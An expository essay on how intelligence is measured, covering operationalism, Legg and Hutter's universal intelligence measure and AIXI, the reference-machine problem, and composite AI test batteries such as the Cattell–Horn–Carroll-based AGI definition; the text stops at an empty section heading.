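# Measuring intelligence by task performance and explaining how it works

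## Scoring an agent and explaining it

People who study intelligence in humans, animals or machines ask how well an agent does across a range of tasks, and what about the agent makes it do that well. The answer to the first question is a number or a set of numbers. The answer to the second is an explanation in terms of the agent's parts: what it can remember, how it predicts the results of its actions, and how it chooses between them. The two answers are easily confused, for instance when someone takes a high score on a reasoning test to show that a machine reasons.

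An agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a rat in a maze or a person sitting an exam. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including the rule that scores it. A task is an environment with a goal, and a score is a number for how far the agent got towards that goal. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews a long list of psychologists' definitions of intelligence and finds three recurring elements: an individual, surroundings that the individual does not fully know, and some notion of success. It condenses these into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then into a formula that averages reward over every computable environment.

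Evaluators usually combine an agent's scores on several tasks by taking the expected performance, an average that weights each score by the probability or importance of its task. If an agent scores s₁ to sₙ on n tasks, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, its expected performance is w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ.

An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it. If intelligence is measured by task performance, the more intelligent agent is the one with the higher total score on the tasks. A structural account explains a capability by describing the agent's parts, what they do and how they fit together.

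### Four tasks and a fifth

Suppose that two agents, A and B, take the same four tasks, with scores between 0 and 1.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Agent B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Under equal weights, B leads A by 0.55 to 0.50. If tasks 1 and 2 each count four times as much as any other task, A leads by 0.74 to 0.55. B's total is the same under any weights because it scores 0.55 on every task. A's total is 0.1 + 0.8W, where W is the combined share of the weight on tasks 1 and 2, and A overtakes B once W passes 0.5625. The agents themselves don't change, so whoever chooses the weights decides which one counts as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem, both for human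 intelligence tests and for their own formula.

The totals don't determine how either agent will score on a fifth task, since any score from 0 to 1 is consistent with the first four. Predicting that score requires an extra assumption, and the simplest is that the fifth task is drawn at random from the same pool as the others. The natural guess for A is then 0.5, but A has never scored near 0.5, and if its scores continue as they began, that guess will be wrong by 0.4 every time. The guess of 0.55 for B looks much safer. The total is therefore some use for predicting B and very little for predicting A, and we can't tell from 0.50 and 0.55 alone which kind of agent we have.

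DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) observe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this average can't be used to make an informed estimate of the model's chance of solving a particular problem, even when one problem is clearly easy and another clearly hard, and that it is a poor guide to performance on other mathematics tests.

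B's even scores could be misleading, because a score on one task is usually an average over many items. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives the example of a broad knowledge test that mixes recall of facts with plausibility judgments and multi-step reasoning. Each of B's 0.55s might be the average of a 0.9 on one kind of item and a 0.2 on another.

A better forecast would presumably require knowing why A succeeds on tasks 1 and 2 and fails on tasks 3 and 4. Suppose that the first two tasks need only what is in front of the agent, while the last two need it to recall something it saw earlier. Perhaps A has no memory that lasts from one observation to the next. The forecast for the fifth task would then be near 0.1 if that task needs such memory, and quite possibly near 0.9 if it does not. Or perhaps A's builders trained it on tasks 1 and 2 until it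 had stored the answers, in which case it will probably fail the fifth task whatever that task requires. Both explanations fit the four scores exactly. Examining A's internals might show which is right. So might an extra test, such as task 1 with its details changed, though choosing that test takes a guess about how A works inside.

A profile of a system's abilities explains more about its performance than a total score does, but less than an examination of its internal workings. Zhou and colleagues rate the demands of a task and the abilities of a system on a common set of scales. In their illustration, a system with ability levels (1, 2, 4, 2) meets a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The average ability is well above the average demand, but the method predicts failure because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2. Because the profile is inferred from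 behaviour, it shows which abilities fall short but doesn't identify the part of the system responsible.

It is also unsafe to forecast from the labels on the tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 language models on 56 benchmarks (standard test sets for AI). Rankings on a "reasoning" benchmark often agreed as closely with rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks as with those on other "reasoning" benchmarks. If A's fifth task is called a reasoning task, and tasks 1 and 2 were too, the shared label is weak evidence that A will do well on the fifth.

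### Concepts fixed by their measurement

The idea that a measuring procedure can define a concept comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and at those pressures every existing gauge broke down. He had to keep inventing new ones, which gave him a practical reason to ask what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he answered that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009).

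Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a football pitch by laying a ruler along it, the distance to the moon by timing a light signal there and back, and the distance to a far star by a much longer chain of inference. For Bridgman these were different operations and therefore, strictly, different concepts. He accepted using one word for them as a practical convenience, as long as the methods gave matching numbers wherever their ranges overlapped. But he warned that a concept does not automatically extend beyond the domain where it was first defined. On his strict view, a total over four tasks describes only those four, and we can't assume that it extends to the fifth.

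After the US Army tested its recruits in the First World War, its psychologists reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which caused public alarm. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in a series of magazine articles. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), he wrote that people mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule or a pair of scales because its results are numbers, although we have learned to isolate length and weight, in soldiers and bricks alike, and have not done the same for intelligence. A week later, in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he imagined a committee of sports experts who had to devise a one-hour test of every man's athletic capacity for his whole career.

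In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition, wished that his profession had picked a more technical word, and offered it only as a starting point until further observation allowed a broader one. The line has long been repeated as a joke about psychologists. Under this definition, a national average "mental age" of fourteen was no cause for alarm, because it measured only performance on the tests, and adults keep gaining skill and knowledge. Competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, and nobody doubted the surgeons' value.

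The same article goes beyond its own definition by trying to explain the scores as well as record them. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and Boring explained this by a "common factor" in all the tests, alongside special abilities particular to each. He compared intelligence to power in the physicist's sense, and a special ability to a machine that puts the power to use. The machine does nothing without power, which can be observed only through some machine. This analogy is some way short of a structural account, since it leaves open what the power consists of.

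Strict operationalism leaves no room to ask whether a test is any good. If the procedure defines the concept, the procedure measures it correctly by convention, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Donald Gillies. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that equating meanings with operations went too far. Psychologists did want to ask whether their tests were any good, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave them the terms to do so. A construct is an attribute that an investigator postulates and expects to show up in test performance. An experimenter can define the construct of hunger operationally as the time since an animal last ate, but a theorist who means the body's need for food will reject that definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent. Construct validity is the degree to which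 a test measures the property it is said to measure.

AI researchers have since adopted the term construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a language model's capabilities as constructs, which can't be measured directly the way height can. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

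BBQ, a benchmark for detecting social bias, shows why that is risky. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not settle it. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or merely because it reasons badly. When Desai and colleagues compared rankings, accuracy on BBQ tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked the other bias benchmarks. A higher BBQ accuracy score may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

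### What a definition is for

A total score is often good enough if the purpose is to rank systems. A firm choosing between A and B for a job that consists of the four tasks in known proportions needs only the weights and the scores.

Predicting behaviour takes more than a test score, unless the future resembles the test. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a counsellor who has a client's score on an anxiety test. If the counsellor only needed to predict how much the client's palms would sweat on hearing of a failed exam, a known correlation would be enough. But counsellors have to forecast behaviour in new and even unique situations, for which no one has a correlation, so they must rely on some general idea of what anxiety is and what it leads to.

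A score helps someone building an intelligent system compare attempts, but it gives little guidance on what to try next. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, consider the lack of a specified mechanism an important limitation of Legg and Hutter's definition. Legg and Hutter left mechanisms out on purpose. They regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and learning, and they decline to list these capacities because the right list would depend on the tasks and might include some that humans lack. That seems a fair defence of the definition as a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't help someone work out how to build an intelligent system.

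It is hard to explain how general intelligence works. In the interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Filan asked Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, for a technical definition of general intelligence. Ngo replied that its components obviously include memory and some kind of planning, but that nobody could yet say which combinations of components amount to general intelligence, or how. He hoped for a more precise concept in time, and pointed out that the industrial revolution began before anyone had a precise concept of energy.

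Temperature, an example Cronbach and Meehl use, is a more encouraging precedent. People first judged temperature by touch. A column of mercury roughly agreed with touch but proved a better instrument, because observers agreed on its readings and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same mark. It was useful for a long time before the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of particles too small to see, accounted for why the mercury rises.

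### Ability and the motivation to use it

A low score may reflect a lack of interest rather than a lack of ability. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, the subject sees a short sequence of shapes and picks the one that continues the pattern. A child who could solve most of the items but does not care to might tick boxes at random. By an operational definition, the resulting score is the child's intelligence, but most people would say that the test had failed to measure it.

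In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) began with Legg's definition of intelligence, which he paraphrased as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. In the version first posted, he objected that this definition combines an understanding of how to perform a task with the motivation to apply that understanding, and he used "intelligence" for the understanding alone.

The example of the child with the matrices comes from a reader's comment on *AGI safety from first principles*, which offered it as a case where Ngo's wording and Legg and Hutter's differ. Ngo replied that he did not really see what it was meant to show, since Legg and Hutter's framework builds the goal into the environment through the reward. He is right about the framework, and that is arguably why the example matters. A child whom the reward does not motivate just does badly in that environment,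 and the formula does not separately measure what the child could have done. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying that if an agent has no desire to use its intelligence, that intelligence is unobservable and "of no practical consequence". But the unused ability seems to matter to anyone who has to predict the agent, because motivation can change from one setting to the next while ability stays the same.

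Psychologists handle the problem through how they define intelligence and how they design tests. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as a maximal capacity rather than what a person typically does, and cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between measured intelligence and typical intellectual engagement. A tester therefore has to get the subject's best effort and make sure the subject knows what the task is. The second requirement is hard to meet with animals. Experimenters can't tell a rat what the goal is, so they reward it with food. Legg and Hutter note that this makes it hard to separate solving the task from finding out what the task is, and they expect the same difficulty with machines.

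Agent A's score of 0.1 on task 3 could mean that A cannot do the task, is not trying, or has not worked out what earns the reward. A tester can raise the reward or make the goal clearer and run the task again. If the score jumps to 0.8, A very probably had the ability all along. If it stays at 0.1, the tester has learned much less, because some other change might still raise it.

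## Expected reward over all computable environments

When an evaluator averages a handful of task scores, the choice of tasks and weights can decide which agent wins. Legg and Hutter tried to take that choice out of the evaluator's hands. Their measure covers every environment that a computer program could describe, and the length of the shortest such program fixes the environment's weight. They call the result universal intelligence and write it as

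Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and the sum runs over all computable environments. The sum is weighted, like w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, but has infinitely many terms.

### The formula, one symbol at a time

The agent π is a rule that takes the whole history so far (every observation, reward and action) and gives a probability for each possible next action. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. "Always guess one" is an agent, and with fair coins it wins half the time. A cleverer agent keeps count of the heads and changes its guess if the coins seem biased.

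Like the agent, the environment μ is a rule that takes the history and gives probabilities for what comes next, in this case the next observation and reward. In the coin game, a guess of one earns a reward with probability 1/2, and a guess of zero or two earns one with probability 1/4. The goal needs no separate symbol because the environment includes the rule that assigns rewards.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, and the difficulty here is timing. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 steps it trails by about 900 to 936. The usual remedy is to shrink each reward by a constant factor for every step of delay. But with a factor of 0.95 an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead,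 and somebody has to pick the factor. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. V then always lies between 0 and 1, and each environment has its own timetable of rewards. (The coin game would qualify only if its payouts shrank as play went on.)

An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities. Its outcomes may still be random. A fair coin is computable because a program can calculate that heads has probability 1/2, even though no program can predict the tosses. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity, using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a trillion 0s has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. The shortest program for a random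 string of a trillion 0s and 1s almost certainly has to contain nearly the whole string. Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58, but the correct answer on an intelligence test is 10. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that favours simple explanations does well on average, though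 it can still be unlucky. They imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering "yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but on the thirteenth it gets the player shot. A player who hadn't spotted the pattern might answer "no" and survive by luck, but averaging over many environments mostly removes the effect of luck.

An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. An environment can have an intricate program but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but very easy. The weight depends only on the length of the environment's shortest description, not on how hard it is to earn reward there.

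The definition places no limits on the agent's internal workings. Since π is only a mapping from histories to actions, a clever algorithm, a person pressing keys and an impossibly large lookup table all get the same score if they act alike. The resources needed to run the agent don't affect its score either. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person.

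### From random moves to AIXI

To show that the measure ranks agents sensibly, Legg and Hutter start with the simplest agent and work up. An agent that acts at random still gets some reward, because some environments give high reward whatever the agent does, but it exploits no regularities. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does extremely well in one environment. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the measure, and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment. Its universal intelligence is therefore very low.

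The next agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each pair of observation and action. It takes the action with the highest average for the current observation 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Legg and Hutter rank it above Deep Blue because it can pick up basic regularities in a great many environments. But it can't handle an environment that gives reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, because its table doesn't include the previous action. Extending the table to cover the last two observations, rewards and actions solves this problem.

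Even the longer table fails in an environment modeled on a playground slide. At each step k, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb, for no reward. Once at the top, it slides down on the next step whatever it does, and sliding at step k earns a reward of 2^(−k).

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total, continuing forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest every time | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 1/16 |
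| Climb and slide, over and over | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/3 |

An agent that considers only the next reward compares 1/32 for resting with 0 for climbing, so it rests. An agent that adds up the next two rewards compares 3/64 for resting twice with 16/64 for climbing and sliding, so it climbs. Looking one step further multiplies the total reward over the whole run by more than five.

The figure of 1/3 is for an agent that climbs from the first step. An agent that must learn about the slide by trial and error will earn less, perhaps much less, because after ten steps the remaining rewards add up to less than a thousandth. A longer table also takes longer to fill, which could reduce an agent's reward in environments where a short table is enough. Legg and Hutter claim only that their order holds "in general", and they concede that for more complex agents it is usually hard to prove which scores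 higher.

No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, because AIXI maximises the average that Υ calculates. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from earlier work on AIXI. AIXI starts with every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about where it is, each with probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then works out the expected reward of every possible course of action across all the hypotheses, and takes the first action of the best one. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because it tries something unfamiliar whenever the information is likely to raise later rewards enough to make that worthwhile. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI has the highest weighted average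 reward but doesn't earn the most in every environment.

Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would fall on this scale. Much of the human brain specialises in handling input from human senses, and they suspect that people might not score far above some learning algorithms.

Each successive agent adds a mechanism: a table, then a longer memory, then lookahead, and finally a complete stock of models. Legg and Hutter supplied these mechanisms themselves, along with environments where they help. The formula scores only the resulting agent's performance, so the mechanism can't be inferred from the score. For example, an agent that blindly alternates between two actions, starting with the climb, has no table, memory of rewards or lookahead, yet it does as well as any agent can both on the slide and in the environment that rewards changing actions. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*,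 proved more generally that for any deterministic environment and any deterministic agent, there is a second agent that ignores everything it observes and earns exactly the same reward by replaying the first agent's moves. This is a good reason to average over many environments, as Legg and Hutter do over all computable ones.

### A measure that nobody can compute

No general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a string. A search can test short programs, but some run for a very long time, and no method can always tell whether such a program will eventually finish. A search can therefore show that K(μ) is at most, for example, 500 bits, but may never rule out 400. Since K is incomputable, so are Υ and AIXI.

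Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind of regularity, so in practice people run a collection of statistical tests. But if those tests defined randomness, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter prefer to define the ideal and then look for better tests of it.

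This reverses Bridgman's approach, which started from the measuring procedure. Universal intelligence is defined in terms of operations, but nobody can carry them out. The advantage is that people can sensibly ask whether a given test measures it well, which strict operationalism doesn't allow.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, so Legg and Hutter's formula assumes a reference machine, a universal computer whose language sets the lengths. This choice has a limited effect on Kolmogorov complexity. If a translator between two languages takes 100 bits, switching languages adds at most 100 bits to any complexity, which is trivial for a string of a trillion random digits. But in Υ the complexity is an exponent, so 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could reorder agents, but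 expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved that the measure is unbiased only with some constraint on the machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how drastically the choice of reference machine can affect scores. They use a version of the measure with discounting, which also keeps scores between 0 and 1. In one environment, the first action determines all rewards, with action α bringing a reward of 1 at every step and action β bringing nothing. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, every agent that starts with α scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with β scores below 0.001. We can choose β to be the first action AIXI takes when its own hypotheses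 come from some other machine. AIXI then scores close to zero, while an agent that takes α once and then ignores its observations scores close to the maximum.

A badly chosen machine can also make AIXI perform poorly while the measure stays fixed. For any computable behaviour, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which AIXI gives high probability to never receiving reward again if it departs from that behaviour. They call this a dogmatic prior. AIXI then keeps to the behaviour as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, and therefore never collects evidence that its belief is wrong. In a task that rewards predicting the next bit of a sequence, it could keep getting only a third of the bits right, when tossing a coin would get half. The same construction shows that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the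 maximum on some machine.

Dependence on the choice of reference machine seems a more serious problem than incomputability, because better approximations don't reduce it. Two evaluators with unlimited computing power could still correctly rank the same agents in opposite orders if they used different reference machines.

Nobody has managed to say which machines are natural, so insisting on a natural machine doesn't settle the choice. One proposal is to require short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one, but Leike and Hutter note that the standard machine then has to be chosen. The requirement also might not exclude dogmatic machines. Suppose a dogmatic machine makes AIXI keep to a prescribed behaviour whenever it expects a reward above 0.001. By Leike and Hutter's figures, programs for the standard machine need only ten extra bits to run on this one. The translator in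 the other direction has to include a description of the behaviour, which is short if the behaviour is simple. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the machine.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, partly constrain the choice of machine. They allow negative rewards and ask for machines on which every environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image, with rewards and punishments swapped. On such a machine, any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0. Symmetry also rules out the simple rigged machine above, because the mirror image, in which α is the ruinous action, would have to carry equal weight. Many other biases remain, because Alexander and Hutter's method can make any machine symmetric, including one whose language gives chess environments unusually short descriptions. They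 suggest that dependence on the machine could be a feature, because an evaluator who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose that machine on purpose. That could be useful, but it means giving up on a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of weights.

Another response is to let agents train on sample environments first. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that AIXI will then score well on any machine. An AIXI that had met the α-or-β trap a few times in training would presumably avoid it. Leike and Hutter's agents get no training, so their results don't directly contradict this claim, but they do show how much an agent's score depends on training.

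Another option is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can fix AIXI's failure to learn the best behaviour. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. One exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss approaches the best possible performance on average over time, whatever the machine, but only by trying actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

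### Simple environments and free lunches

According to Alexander, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's Υ depends almost entirely on the rest. He considers this a bias towards agents that do well in simple environments. He proposes instead to treat environments as voters, each voting for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. An ultrafilter, a device from mathematical logic, then determines the winner from the infinitely many votes. But mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of the kind of ultrafilter required, so the method is even further from practical use than Υ.

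How bad the bias is depends partly on what fits into 100 bits. Legg and Veness generated random environments in a minimal programming language and read through some of them. Programs of fewer than five symbols did nothing interesting, but by about 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to them. The language has roughly ten symbols, so a 30-symbol program takes about 100 bits. "Simple" environments in Alexander's sense therefore include some that would baffle most people, though these may still be nothing like the environments anyone cares about.

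A more radical objection is that universal intelligence cannot exist. According to "no free lunch" theorems, which go back to David Wolpert's work, all methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Suppose an agent must predict the next bit of a sequence, and every sequence is equally likely. Whatever the agent has seen so far, half of the possible sequences continue with 0 and half with 1. Every prediction method therefore gets half the bits right on average, and learning from earlier bits does not help.

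Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure doesn't use. Under weights of 2^(−K(μ)), a sequence that has been all 0s for a thousand steps is far more likely to continue with 0, so an agent that learns the pattern does better than one that doesn't. They allow that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can do, but they know of none. Hibbard did prove a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of their measure that replaces universal computers with finite state machines.

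The reply successfully defends the formula. It also means that, under this definition, one agent can be more intelligent than another only because simpler environments get more weight. A critic can still ask why the real world should resemble a draw from that distribution, and a mathematical argument alone can't answer this.

### Sampling programs to get a score

Legg and Veness turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. Calculating the complexity of each environment would be impractical. An earlier test with a similar basis had to run over two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. Legg and Veness instead generate programs at random, bit by bit. The chance of producing any particular program halves with each extra bit, so shorter programs appear more often, in the proportion the definition requires. An agent's score, which they call its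 Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, is the simple average of its rewards over the sampled programs.

They chose BF, a language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added a ninth symbol that writes a random value. They discarded any program that exceeded 1,000 computing steps in a single turn. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of all its rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

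They tested six agents. The simplest, random, chooses its actions at random. Freq records the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Q(λ) is a more general form of Q(0), and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, builds a model from recent history and simulates possible futures before it acts. In most tests, each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 steps in each environment, scores rose in the order listed here, from random to MC-AIXI.

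In shorter runs all the scores fell. Five of the agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI fell in the ranking. Legg and Veness think its model of the world learns slowly but is the most powerful in the end, and their first attempts to speed it up failed. The ranking therefore depends on the length of the run. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid such a setting by building the timing of rewards into the environments, but the practical version needs one.

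Legg and Veness also used the test to study how an agent's mechanism affects its score. MC-AIXI has one setting for how many futures it simulates and another for how much history its model can use. More simulation consistently raised the score. More history helped up to a depth of 8 and then seemed to stop helping, although the error bars were too wide to be sure. This comes closer to a structural finding than anything in the ladder of agents, because it shows how much each part contributes. But the experimenters could measure this only because they already knew what the parts were and could adjust them.

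The main evidence for the test is that agents scored in the order Legg and Veness expected. This is reasonable evidence, but it would be hard to use the test to overturn anyone's expectations. Legg and Veness say that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct. Their results held up when they changed the number of symbols or the order of the outputs, but these were small changes to BF, the only reference machine they tried. Because BF was also the first they tried, they had some hope that there was nothing special about it. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the experiment and got results close to the originals for Freq and the three Q-learning agents, but different values for MC-AIXI, the agent that mattered most to the theory.

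### The measure in recent work

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter both co-wrote, uses the measure to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI at the far end. Genewein and colleagues say that this use is "not literal". They don't calculate any scores, and use the measure to explain what it would mean for a system to become more and more general. They also caution against comparing AIXI with a finished language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm and should be compared with the model's design and training procedure together. A specialised system may well do better than AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks, but as the set becomes broader AIXI eventually does better, provided that it has had the same training data.

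They treat the choice of reference machine as a problem that may matter in practice. Another problem, which has become more prominent since 2007, is that the agent in Legg and Hutter's framework stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI or a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and have to reason about others like themselves.

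Genewein and colleagues also discuss the complaint that performance across all computable worlds is the wrong measure if we want AI that is useful in ours. One could restrict the sum to tasks of current or future human interest, which would give up many of AIXI's guarantees, or keep every environment and give more weight to the relevant ones. Both options require someone to decide which tasks are of interest.

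## Finite task suites and what a total score means

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't need a list of tasks, but nobody can calculate it. An evaluator who wants an actual number has to list tasks, then decide how much each one counts, what performance earns full marks and how to combine the scores. Any of these decisions can greatly change the total for the same system.

### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll battery

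*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) states these decisions openly. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them, and it provides a battery of tests for AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the tasks from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over about a century by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. General ability is at the top, broad abilities such as working memory are below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction or spatial scanning are at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory, openly or implicitly. The team derived ten domains from the theory's broad abilities and made each worth 10 points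 out of 100.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out what a shopper can't know about a sealed can | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
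| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

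GPT-4 and GPT-5 are OpenAI language models from March 2023 and August 2025. Most of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model showed any appreciable ability to store new information long term. Both received none of the four points available for not making things up, which is why retrieval stayed at 4.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed dataset. Anyone can try the tasks on a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the battery harder to outgrow than an ordinary benchmark, but different graders may arrive at different totals.

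The scores are already old, since the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Other composite scores cover later models. On the capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5. But those points can't be converted into a percentage of a well-educated adult's ability, and they don't show whether the newer model can remember a conversation from the day before.

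### Choosing tasks and weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5's total would rise to 66% if knowledge, literacy and mathematics each counted double, and would fall to 50% if the three memory domains did. The total also depends on the weights within domains. The speed domain has ten one-point tests, including one for moving a mouse pointer quickly, while planning is worth one point in total.

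Leaving out whole domains has a larger effect. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. Other papers interpret the same theory differently. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives half of the total to sensory and motor domains and half to the other domains it scores. It leaves memory and speed to a separate measure. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) does the same and keeps only five domains. Without the memory domains and speed, GPT-5's average in the table above would be 77%.

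Commercial indexes show the same effect. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, replaced three older tests in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index at the start of 2026. The Decoder reported that the leading models then scored at most 50 points, compared with 73 in the previous version, although the models hadn't got worse.

Some conclusions hold under any choice of weights. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead. For agents A and B, the winner depended on the weights. The table therefore gives much better support for the claim that GPT-5 is the more capable model than for the claim that it is 57% of the way to any particular level of ability.

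### Adding scores and multiplying them

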